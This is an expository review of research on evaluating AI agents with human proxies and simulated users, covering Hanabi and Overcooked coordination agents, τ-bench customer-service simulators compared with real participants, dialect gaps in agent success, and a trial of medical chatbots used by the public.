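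Four years later, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another. The correlation between team score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.35, and 0.20 when the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random. Players could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were for cards the agent could have known were unplayable.

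In the larger study, some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, so the 2021 result applies to Other-Play, not to learned agents in general. An Off-Belief agent learns to interpret its partner's moves as if the partner had chosen them from the facts of the game alone, which leaves little room for private conventions. At higher levels of the method, the agent assumes a partner from the level below.

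Siu and colleagues paired every agent with a mixed pool of other Hanabi programs. Other-Play had the highest average score, 16.4, compared with 13.5 for the fourth level of Off-Belief Learning. But people rated Other-Play low and the Off-Belief agents high, so choosing an agent by its scores with other bots would have meant choosing the wrong one. When the random agent was excluded, scores in the mixed pool had no detectable correlation with people's ratings (0.05).

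### Building a partner from recorded games

Few research groups can recruit 241 people every time they change an agent. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer human proxies for Hanabi as a standard replacement for recruited players. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi together. Of these, 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three.

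They first trained programs to imitate the players. Each program predicted a player's next move from everything that player had seen and done so far in the game. Imitation alone produced fragile partners, because a small mistake could lead to a position unlike any in the recordings. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the imitation programs scored zero about 71% of the time. Under the challenge's rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, however many cards it has played.

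The researchers then let the programs practise through self-play, which on its own would have encouraged private codes. To prevent this, they added a penalty for moving away from the imitation. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_play(θ) + λ · D(π_B ‖ π_θ)

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the proxy's neural network.
- L_play is the ordinary self-play loss. It falls as the proxy becomes more likely to make moves that lead to high scores. The researchers used a standard algorithm, independent PPO, which limits how far each update can change the proxy's behaviour.
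- π_B gives the probability of each move under the original imitation, and π_θ gives the same for the proxy.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_B(a) · log[π_B(a) / π_θ(a)], where the sum runs over all possible moves a. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows large when the proxy almost never makes a move that the imitation considers likely.
- λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. The final proxies used values from 0.1 to 0.3.

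Suppose, for example, that the imitation gives one move a probability of 80% and another 20%. A proxy that gives each move 50% has a divergence of 0.19. A proxy that gives the first move only 1% has a divergence of 3.19, about 17 times as much. The penalty is therefore small when the proxy shifts between moves that people might make, but large when it abandons the usual human move.

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the penalty by training two-player agents with different values of λ. With λ at zero, the agent still played well with itself but badly with the imitation program, and it predicted only 33% of human moves in games kept out of training. The imitation program predicted 67%, and an agent with λ at 0.2 predicted 63%. With λ at 0.7, the penalty was too strong and the fragility returned, with the agent scoring zero in 113 of 5,000 games with itself, compared with none at 0.2.

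Playing with copies of themselves, the finished proxies averaged about 23 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games. The share of three-player games with a score of zero fell from 71% to 0.3%.

### One registered run against hidden partners

If the proxies were public, a team could train its agent with them until the agent had learned their particular habits. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep the four proxies on their own server, where an agent can exchange moves with them but can't inspect them or see its own cards. They also withhold most of the recordings, releasing only 3,079 games.

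A team registers its evaluation in advance and receives a key that works for one run of 1,000 games in each setting. Without this limit, a team could submit many versions of an agent and report the luckiest. The results go automatically onto a public leaderboard, which makes it harder to drop a disappointing result.

The first leaderboard consists of the researchers' own entries. Agents that learned from human games had only a small public sample.

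| Agent | How it works | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | Self-play designed to avoid private codes | 21.0 | – |
| Best response to imitation | Trains with an imitation of people, like Carroll's agent | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | Trains with many self-play agents of different skill | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | Self-play that disregards colour names | 13.9 | 12.9 |
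| Proxy method, small sample | Imitation, then self-play with the penalty | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | Trains with copies of itself | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | LLM with a description of the players' conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM with only the state of the game | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Imitation | Copies the moves in the small sample | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Off-Belief Learning won the two-player games without human data. When the researchers gave the best-response agent an imitation based on all the recordings, the agent scored 22.6, almost what the proxies scored with each other (22.8), so its lower place in the table reflects how little it could learn from the public sample.

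DeepSeek-R1's 0.6-point lead in the table's three-player scores is not meaningful, because it played only 100 games. A Hanabi score lies between 0 and 25, so its standard deviation can't be more than 12.5. At that maximum, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points for an average over 1,000 games and about 2.5 points for an average over 100. Three-player teams could also include two copies of the agent under test and one proxy, so those scores partly measure how well the agent plays with itself.

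The self-play and fictitious co-play entries each come from a single training run. A private code depends on chance events in training, so another run of the same method might produce an agent that coordinates better or worse with the proxies. Playing more games with the same agents would not remove this uncertainty.

Average scores also don't show how failures are distributed. Other-Play averaged 13.9 in two-player games, but its median was 19. It often played well with the proxies but sometimes lost all its lives.

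An optional second part of the challenge asks agents to predict people's moves in unseen games. The imitation agent was the best predictor among the entries but had the worst score as a partner. The best-response agent was among the worst at prediction but came second in the two-player games. Resembling people is evidently a different ability from playing well with them, and a proxy for people needs to resemble them.

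### Language models at the Hanabi table

DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for Hanabi. In two-player games with the proxies, its median score was 0, whether or not it was given the description of the conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, report a score of 14.2 for the same model in two-player games with a copy of itself. The two results are not comparable, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life, while the challenge sets that team's score to zero.

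The study covered 17 LLMs, mostly in teams made up of copies of one model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. The instructions also affected scores greatly. When the researchers added strategy advice and a list of what each player could deduce, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost about 4.

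LLMs may be less likely to develop private codes than agents that learn Hanabi from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues mixed two models in the same teams. With copies of itself, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between those two averages, whereas the scores of the learned agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* collapsed when the agents were mixed. A likely reason is that both models learned from much of the same human writing, but the study mixed only one pair of models, with ten games for each team size. It had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people could understand the models' hints.

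### How closely the proxies resemble people

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the hidden proxies with people in several ways. In two-player games kept out of training, the proxies' preferred move matched the person's move 63% of the time, and the person's move was among the proxies' top four 95% of the time. A position often allows several sensible moves, so a perfect match is unlikely. In three-player games, the preferred move matched about 44% of the time. These figures are somewhat lower than those for the imitation programs, so the extra practice made the proxies stronger but somewhat less like people.

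The proxies' general habits were also close to people's. In two-player games, when they could give a hint, people did so on 47% of turns and the two proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. Because two players can give the same number of hints but mean different things by them, the researchers also went through one game move by move, and found that the proxies followed the website's conventions in 88% of moves. They considered the mistakes human-like, since most came from confusing one convention with another.

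All of this evidence comes from games in which the partners share the same conventions. In the challenge, the proxies have to respond to agents that may break those conventions, and the recordings show little of how people react to that. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy can allow for a partner with different conventions because it takes the whole history of a game into account. The history does give it the information to do so, but it had hardly any such partners to learn from. A proxy also doesn't adapt from one game to the next, while a person would start to learn the agent's habits, as Carroll's players did.

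The recordings come from a single community, the players on hanab.live, who follow a detailed published set of rules about what each hint means, called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine in different ways, so the recordings still contain a variety of styles. That is a fair answer for players within the community, but it doesn't extend to a family that has never read the rules and might interpret the same hint quite differently.

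The recorded players also scored high, averaging 23.1 points in two-player games. No recorded game has a score of zero, so games lost by running out of lives seem to be missing. *The Hanabi Challenge* had warned of a related bias in online games, where people often leave once a perfect score is out of reach. A good leaderboard result is therefore best read as a prediction of how an agent will do with strong players from one school of play.

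Some indirect evidence supports the proxies. They scored much higher with Off-Belief Learning than with Other-Play, which agrees with people's ratings in the 2025 study. The mixed pool of bots had put the two in the opposite order. But this evidence compares scores with ratings, and the two studies used different versions of Other-Play.

Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that ultimately validating the proxies requires play with people, which they left to future work. They suggest comparing people's scores and experiences when playing with a proxy to those when playing with another person. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a design that could be adapted for this, in which 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Even if a proxy passed such a test, researchers would need to know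 whether it ranks other agents in the same order as people do.

### The same agents with three kinds of partner

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. It compares a new training method, CECP, with several earlier ones in the game Overcooked. CECP first trains a group of agents through self-play in many randomly generated kitchens. A new agent then learns to cook with all of them, including less skilled versions saved early in training. It also learns to predict what will happen next in the kitchen, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

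Zhang and colleagues tested the methods with three kinds of partner.

| Partner | Kitchens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from separate training runs of the same method | The original five, plus 100 new ones | CECP first |
| Proxies that imitate Carroll's recorded players | The original five | CECP first |
| 73 people | Two of the original five | CECP first |

Each person played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in random order and in one of the two kitchens. For every game, the researchers drew the agent at random from eight training runs, so that one unusually good or bad run could not decide a method's result. CECP scored significantly higher with people than each of the other five methods. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

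CECP had never trained in the five original kitchens, while most of its rivals had trained separately in each one. This supports the suggestion by Carroll and colleagues that variety might replace much of the human data. Off-Belief Learning, which did not learn from human games, also did well at Hanabi with both proxies and people. However, Zhang and colleagues did not include an agent trained with an imitation of people, so there is still no direct comparison of the two approaches.

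A developer who only wanted the best of these methods could have found it with the proxies, which is encouraging because each test proxy had learned from only three to five recorded games. But two unrelated rankings of six or seven methods would agree on first place by chance about one time in seven. Agreement on first place is also weak evidence that the proxies ranked the other methods correctly, which matters to a developer who uses proxies to choose between two similar versions of an agent. The study cannot show whether imitation proxies still underrate self-play, as Carroll's proxy did, because self-play was not among the six methods that people played with.

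## Customer-service agents tested with simulated and real customers

The proxies for Hanabi and Overcooked learned from recordings of people. Tests of customer-service agents mostly use a simpler proxy, a general-purpose LLM with written instructions to play the customer. One example is τ-bench, the benchmark with the database check, which the company Sierra released in June 2024. Two research teams have since had people play the same customers, which provides direct evidence of how well results with simulated customers predict results with human ones.

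### One task from start to finish

In one airline task, the simulated customer receives a short private brief. The customer, Mia Li, is concise and wants to change her latest booking so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change it, she wants the agent to cancel it and book again.

The agent can't see this brief. It has the airline's policy, the current time (3 pm on 15 May 2024) and a set of commands, called tools, for looking up a customer, cancelling a reservation or booking a flight. Under the policy, a basic economy ticket can't be modified at all, and it can't be cancelled more than 24 hours after purchase. A successful run might go like this.

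1. The customer asks to change a flight, and the agent finds out which booking she means.
2. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that she bought at 6 pm the day before.
3. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket. The customer asks it to cancel and rebook.
4. Only 21 hours have passed, so the agent may cancel. It does so and books a flight to San Francisco.
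5. The customer ends the conversation, and a program compares the database with the stored outcome.

The customer's behaviour matters most in the third step. If the customer forgets about the second option, they may leave with the old ticket, and the agent then fails the check even though it followed every rule. The agent's task is easier when the customer mentions both options at the start, because it doesn't have to work out what to offer.

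### When people played the customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Three separate groups each covered all 165 τ-bench tasks (115 retail and 50 airline), for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 LLMs play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

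The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. The margin of error on the human figure is about four points, so chance doesn't explain the 14-point gap, but this gap is larger than the typical one because it uses the highest of 31 results. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated briefs rather than to greater realism.

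The simulators also wrote differently from people. This table compares people with GPT-4o in the customer's role.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking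 for a different trip.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents by giving complete information early and cooperating after mistakes. Their data show that simulated customers behave differently from real ones and that agents succeed more often with them, but not which of the differences, if any, raises the success rate.

### An index of how closely simulators resemble people

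To compare simulators, the researchers combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- D1 to D4 measure resemblance in style, in the amount and timing of information, in clarification, and in reactions to errors.
- ECE is the calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people over groups of similar tasks.
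- Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation match people's ratings. It equals 100 when they are the same.

Each of D1 to D4 averages several comparisons of the form

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure for some behaviour and H is the human one. For polite messages, GPT-4o gets 100 · 2 · 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For very short messages it gets only about 7. The formula compares ratios, so it is severe on rare behaviours. A simulator that does something in 3% of its messages scores 50 if people do it in 1%, though most conversations would look the same.

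One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A simulator can have a high index without predicting success well. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 but a calibration error of 17.2 percentage points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error of all 31 simulators, at 8.1 points, and an index of only 60.3. Calibration error is therefore worth checking separately when estimating how often an agent will succeed. For comparison, two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on the same measure, and about two thirds of the simulators were within five points of that.

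Instructing the simulated customer to act more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

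### What the database check and the customers disagreed about

The people in this study often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the check to be successful, compared with about 67% of the runs that passed. The check's result therefore barely predicted whether the customer thought a run had worked. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

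Refusals account for some of this. Survey participants could answer that the agent hadn't done the task because of a policy it had clearly explained. Of the runs with that answer, 81% passed the check. In those cases the agent probably did what the company wanted, but the customer didn't get the refund or the new flight.

### Changing only the simulated customer

*Lost in Simulation* first tested GPT-4o as the agent with simulated customers only. It ran all 115 retail tasks three times and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two developers could therefore report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

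The team then chose 18 retail tasks for people to try. To cover easy and hard tasks equally, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks at each possible success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%). Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers defined the calibration error as

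ECE = Σ w_i · |h_i − s_i|

where h_i is the success rate with people at level i, s_i is the rate with simulated customers, and w_i is that level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States it came to 15.1 points. On the tasks where the simulated customers had never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, a gap of 30.8 points. At the 60% level people succeeded 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21.0. Each level had about a sixth of the conversations, so these two contribute 30.8/6 + 21.0/6, or 8.6 points. The other four levels contribute the remaining 6.5 points, which means that their gaps averaged about 9.7.

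The study concludes that simulated customers underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. The averages show that its results largely agree with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that simulators mostly make tasks easier. The overall success rate was 45.2% with people in the United States and 50% with simulated customers. Without those two difficulty levels, the averages are about 50.4% with people and 60% with simulated customers. That 9.6-point difference almost equals the average size of the gaps at the remaining four levels, which is possible only if people did worse at essentially all four. The simulated customers were therefore too optimistic at five of the six levels. The exception is the hardest level, where their success rate was zero and so couldn't be an overestimate.

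### How much of the pattern comes from sorting by luck

A task's result over five runs depends partly on luck. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. When researchers sort tasks by these results, some tasks land in the lowest or highest group by chance. In new runs, the success rates of both groups will tend to move towards the average, even if the customers are the same. This effect, called regression to the mean, could by itself make a simulator's success rates look too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones.

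Its size can be estimated from repeated runs. According to Sierra's *tau-bench*, the project's code page, a GPT-4o agent succeeded at a retail task 60.4% of the time, and succeeded twice in two attempts at the same task 49.1% of the time. If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be 0.604², or 36.5%. The difference, 0.126, is the variance of the true success rates between tasks. The luck in a single run has an average variance of 0.604 − 0.491 = 0.113, and averaging five runs reduces it to 0.023. Real differences between tasks therefore make up 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.023), or about 85%, of the variation in five-run results. That gives

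expected rate in new runs = 60.4 + 0.85 · (rate in the first five runs − 60.4)

| Simulated success in the first five runs | Expected in new simulated runs | People in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 30.8% |
| 20% | 26% | – |
| 40% | 43% | – |
| 60% | 60% | 39.0% |
| 80% | 77% | – |
| 100% | 94% | – |

Regression to the mean thus explains only about 9 of the 31 points at the bottom, and none of the 21 points at the 60% level, because 60% is already close to the average.

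Having only three tasks at each level adds a second source of random variation. At the 60% level, the average true rate of three tasks could easily be ten points above or below the expected value. The 21-point gap there is about two standard deviations, which is weak evidence for one of the largest of six gaps. The remaining gap on the hardest tasks is nearer three standard deviations, so people probably did succeed more often on those, possibly because a single model tends to make the same unhelpful choice in every run, while different people make different choices, some of which work.

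Together, these two kinds of luck would give even a perfectly faithful simulator a calibration error of roughly 8 or 9 points in this design. The estimate assumes that true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions. With the mean and variance above, this distribution predicts three successes in a row on 43.1% of tasks, close to the 43.0% Sierra reports.

By the same estimate, running the unchanged simulator again should move about 10 of the 18 tasks to a different level by chance. When the team told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 moved. The researchers took this as a sign that the wording of the instructions matters, but chance alone could produce a similar result.

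Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the sorting problem by measuring each task's difficulty as the average over all their simulators, so luck affects the sorting much less. Future studies could also sort the tasks with one set of runs and calculate the error with another.

### Differences between groups of customers

*Lost in Simulation* also compared groups of people. In the United States, it recruited White participants who mostly use Standard American English and Black participants who mostly use African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Most groups had about 40 people.

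| Participants | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
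| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. It succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, so nearly all of the simulators' overestimate of its success with people in the United States came from the second group. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group, not far above what chance would produce, and 20.3 points for the second.

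The dialect difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001). The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, they were about 3.5 times as high, but this figure is uncertain because the group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

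It is less clear that dialect is the cause. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate their effects or rule out other differences between the groups. The groups' messages were similar in length and politeness, but the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2%. Analyzing the wording that led to those errors would show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect.

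Whatever causes the gap, a benchmark with one simulated customer can't reveal it, because it produces only one success rate. Telling the simulator where the customer comes from didn't reliably reduce its calibration error. When the team gave it an Indian name and city, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but the same treatment raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Both changes came from new runs and a new sorting of the same 18 tasks, so chance may explain much of them.

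### People playing a part

In both studies, paid participants acted out a brief about someone else's order, so neither study observed real customers. Some participants made mistakes that the real customer wouldn't. *Lost in Simulation* reviewed 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | With simulated customers | With people |
|---|---|---|
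| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A participant who overlooks a line in the brief fails the task, whereas a real shopper already knows what they want. Some of the gap between simulated and human results may therefore come from participants' difficulty in playing a customer. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having an LLM judge check how well each person played the part and discarding the conversations it rejected. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones.

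Role-players can also be easier to serve than real customers. Their brief often supplies an order number that a shopper would have to search for, and they haven't actually lost money or missed a flight. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, so success rates for actual customers could be higher or lower than those both studies report for people playing a role.

### Whether simulated customers follow their instructions

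Researchers can also test a simulated customer against its own brief, without any people. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models this way on 375 tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, an LLM turned the brief and the general rules for simulated users into four to eight requirements, such as not inventing information. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated customer meets every requirement that applies. Because one slip fails the whole conversation, a score of 0.84 with 5.7 requirements per task corresponds to meeting each one about 97% of the time, if slips are independent.

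The agent's average score depended on which simulator played the customer. It was 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini, a weak simulator, and between 72.0% and 79.6% with the other six. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its requirements.

The simulated customers' most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened a call to a phone company with its name and number, although its rules required it to wait. Jain and Sandhu found 480 conversations with this fault. The agent's success rate in them was only about four points lower on average than in conversations without it, and in more than half of the comparisons it was slightly higher. When simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal, the success rate fell by 52 points.

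In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer disclosed too much. But under the "easy mode" explanation, early disclosure should also have raised the success rate by making tasks much easier, and it didn't do so consistently. Something else, perhaps people's misreadings or vaguer requests, may therefore explain more of the lower success with people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 may cope with missing information better than the agents in the human studies did.

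The fidelity score also has limits. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the requirements and judged whether each customer had met them. In the phone tasks, the action log provided an independent check and showed 54 conversations in which the simulated customer had failed to do something necessary, such as changing a setting. The model had judged that 23 of these met every requirement. Even a perfect score would mean only that the simulator follows its rules. Many people give their name at the start of a call without being asked, so a simulator that never does so may be unrealistic even if it follows every rule.

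### Faulty tasks and newer versions

Faulty tasks cause some failures in τ-bench. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong stored answers and contradictory policies. Zhou and colleagues used all 50, so the human success rate of 63.6% may be too low. Wrong stored answers could also explain why participants considered some failed runs successful. The comparison between simulated and human customers still holds because both faced the same faults.

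Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026) includes corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and other contributors. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reported that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the brief doesn't say which to use, so the agent passes only if the card used happens to match the stored answer. If a simulated customer always named the same wrong card, the agent would fail every time, while with human customers it would sometimes pass. Such faults might partly explain why people did better than simulated customers on the three hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, though nobody has checked those tasks for them.

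Yano and colleagues also found an error in the scoring. The benchmark treated an agent's empty replies as technical faults and left the run out of the average if they continued. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, therefore scored 93.3% on the airline tasks. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while the scores of strong models hardly changed.

The simulated customer has more to do in the newer versions. In *τ²-Bench*, which added technical support for mobile phones, the customer has to carry out steps such as restarting a device, and can do only what the state of the phone allows. τ³-Bench added banking tasks, in which the agent has to search a collection of 698 documents, and phone calls with background noise, accents and interruptions. In *τ-Voice*, the study of those calls, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice agents completed 26 to 38% under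 realistic conditions.

The best agents now do much better on the older tasks. In the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on the airline tasks, 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on phone support. The bank tasks are harder. Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, reports that the best score on them rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May, and GPT-5.5 scored between 41% and 46% in Jain and Sandhu's tests. Both human studies used the original tasks, so they give no direct evidence about simulated customers in banking, phone support or voice calls.

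As agents improve, the simulator's mistakes cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Yano and colleagues had an LLM judge assign a cause to each failure of one leading model, GLM-5.2. In retail, the judge attributed 23 failures to the agent, 4 to the test and 36 to the simulated customer. A better agent could not have prevented most of these 63 failures, and differences of a few points between leading agents may be a poor guide to how well they would serve people.

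### What simulated customers are good for

Simulated customers are fast and cheap enough for researchers to run comparisons that would be impractical with people. Yano and colleagues tested 18 models three times on each task, which took about 15,000 conversations. *Lost in Simulation*, the larger of the two human studies, had about 1,440. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the simulated customer's side of a conversation cost between 0.6 and 18 cents. The most expensive simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not the most faithful. It met all its requirements in 77.8% of conversations at 18.4 cents each, while Gemma-31B did so in 84.5% at 1.8 cents each.

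A developer can also run the same simulator before and after changing an agent, with the same briefs and no participants who have learned from the first round. Individual conversations will differ, but enough runs will average out the differences. This works only while the simulator's model remains available, and its provider can withdraw it. Simulators are good at finding faults that don't depend on realism. An agent that gives a forbidden refund has broken the policy even if the simulated customer was polite and unusually articulate.

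Many developers mainly want to know which of two agents is better, and a simulator that is too easy could still rank them correctly if it were equally easy for both. Neither human study can show whether this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent. A simulator whose customers volunteer details could rank the agents wrongly, as in the earlier example of two booking agents, where too many customers were forthcoming. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

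SimulatorArena, the study by Dou and colleagues cited earlier for its tutoring example, comes closer to testing whether simulated users rank agents as people do. It covers 909 conversations about maths and writing, and 18 AI assistants. Results from simulators given a user profile agreed better with people's ratings than results from simulators without one. But the assistants had no database to change or company policy to enforce, and a user's rating of a maths lesson doesn't measure the same thing as whether a booking is correct. For agents like those in τ-bench, researchers would have to test several with both people and simulated customers, then compare the two rankings.

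## Medical chatbots used by members of the public

A program can check a customer-service agent's work from the database record it leaves, but a chatbot that answers medical questions leaves no such record. A test of its usefulness has to score the user's decision instead, such as whether to stay at home with a headache or call an ambulance. Bean, Payne and colleagues published such a test, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They preregistered the trial, filing its design and planned analysis before collecting the data.

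### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios from everyday life, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario gives the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the best of five choices: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the accepted answers.

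The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups, each with a make-up similar to the national population. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants did up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses.

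Each participant played the patient and said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

### What the models knew and what their users concluded

Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenario and the two questions, with no participant involved. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. In every group that used these models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

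Chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, although the paper's abstract says only that they did no better on either this or the choice of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in the choice of care. Overall, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Bean and colleagues' summary on the team's website concludes that people are better off not using chatbots. That conclusion fits the result on naming conditions but is stronger than the result on choice of care supports.

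The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably overstates the difference in understanding. The scoring didn't penalize wrong answers, so a longer list was more likely to include a condition that counted, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing care doesn't have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. It is also much smaller, partly because the models themselves were often wrong.

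Participants who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming conditions, but more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. The less accurate method would therefore have scored higher in a satisfaction survey.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched every conversation for relevant conditions, which gives a figure between the model's own accuracy and the participant's.

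| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

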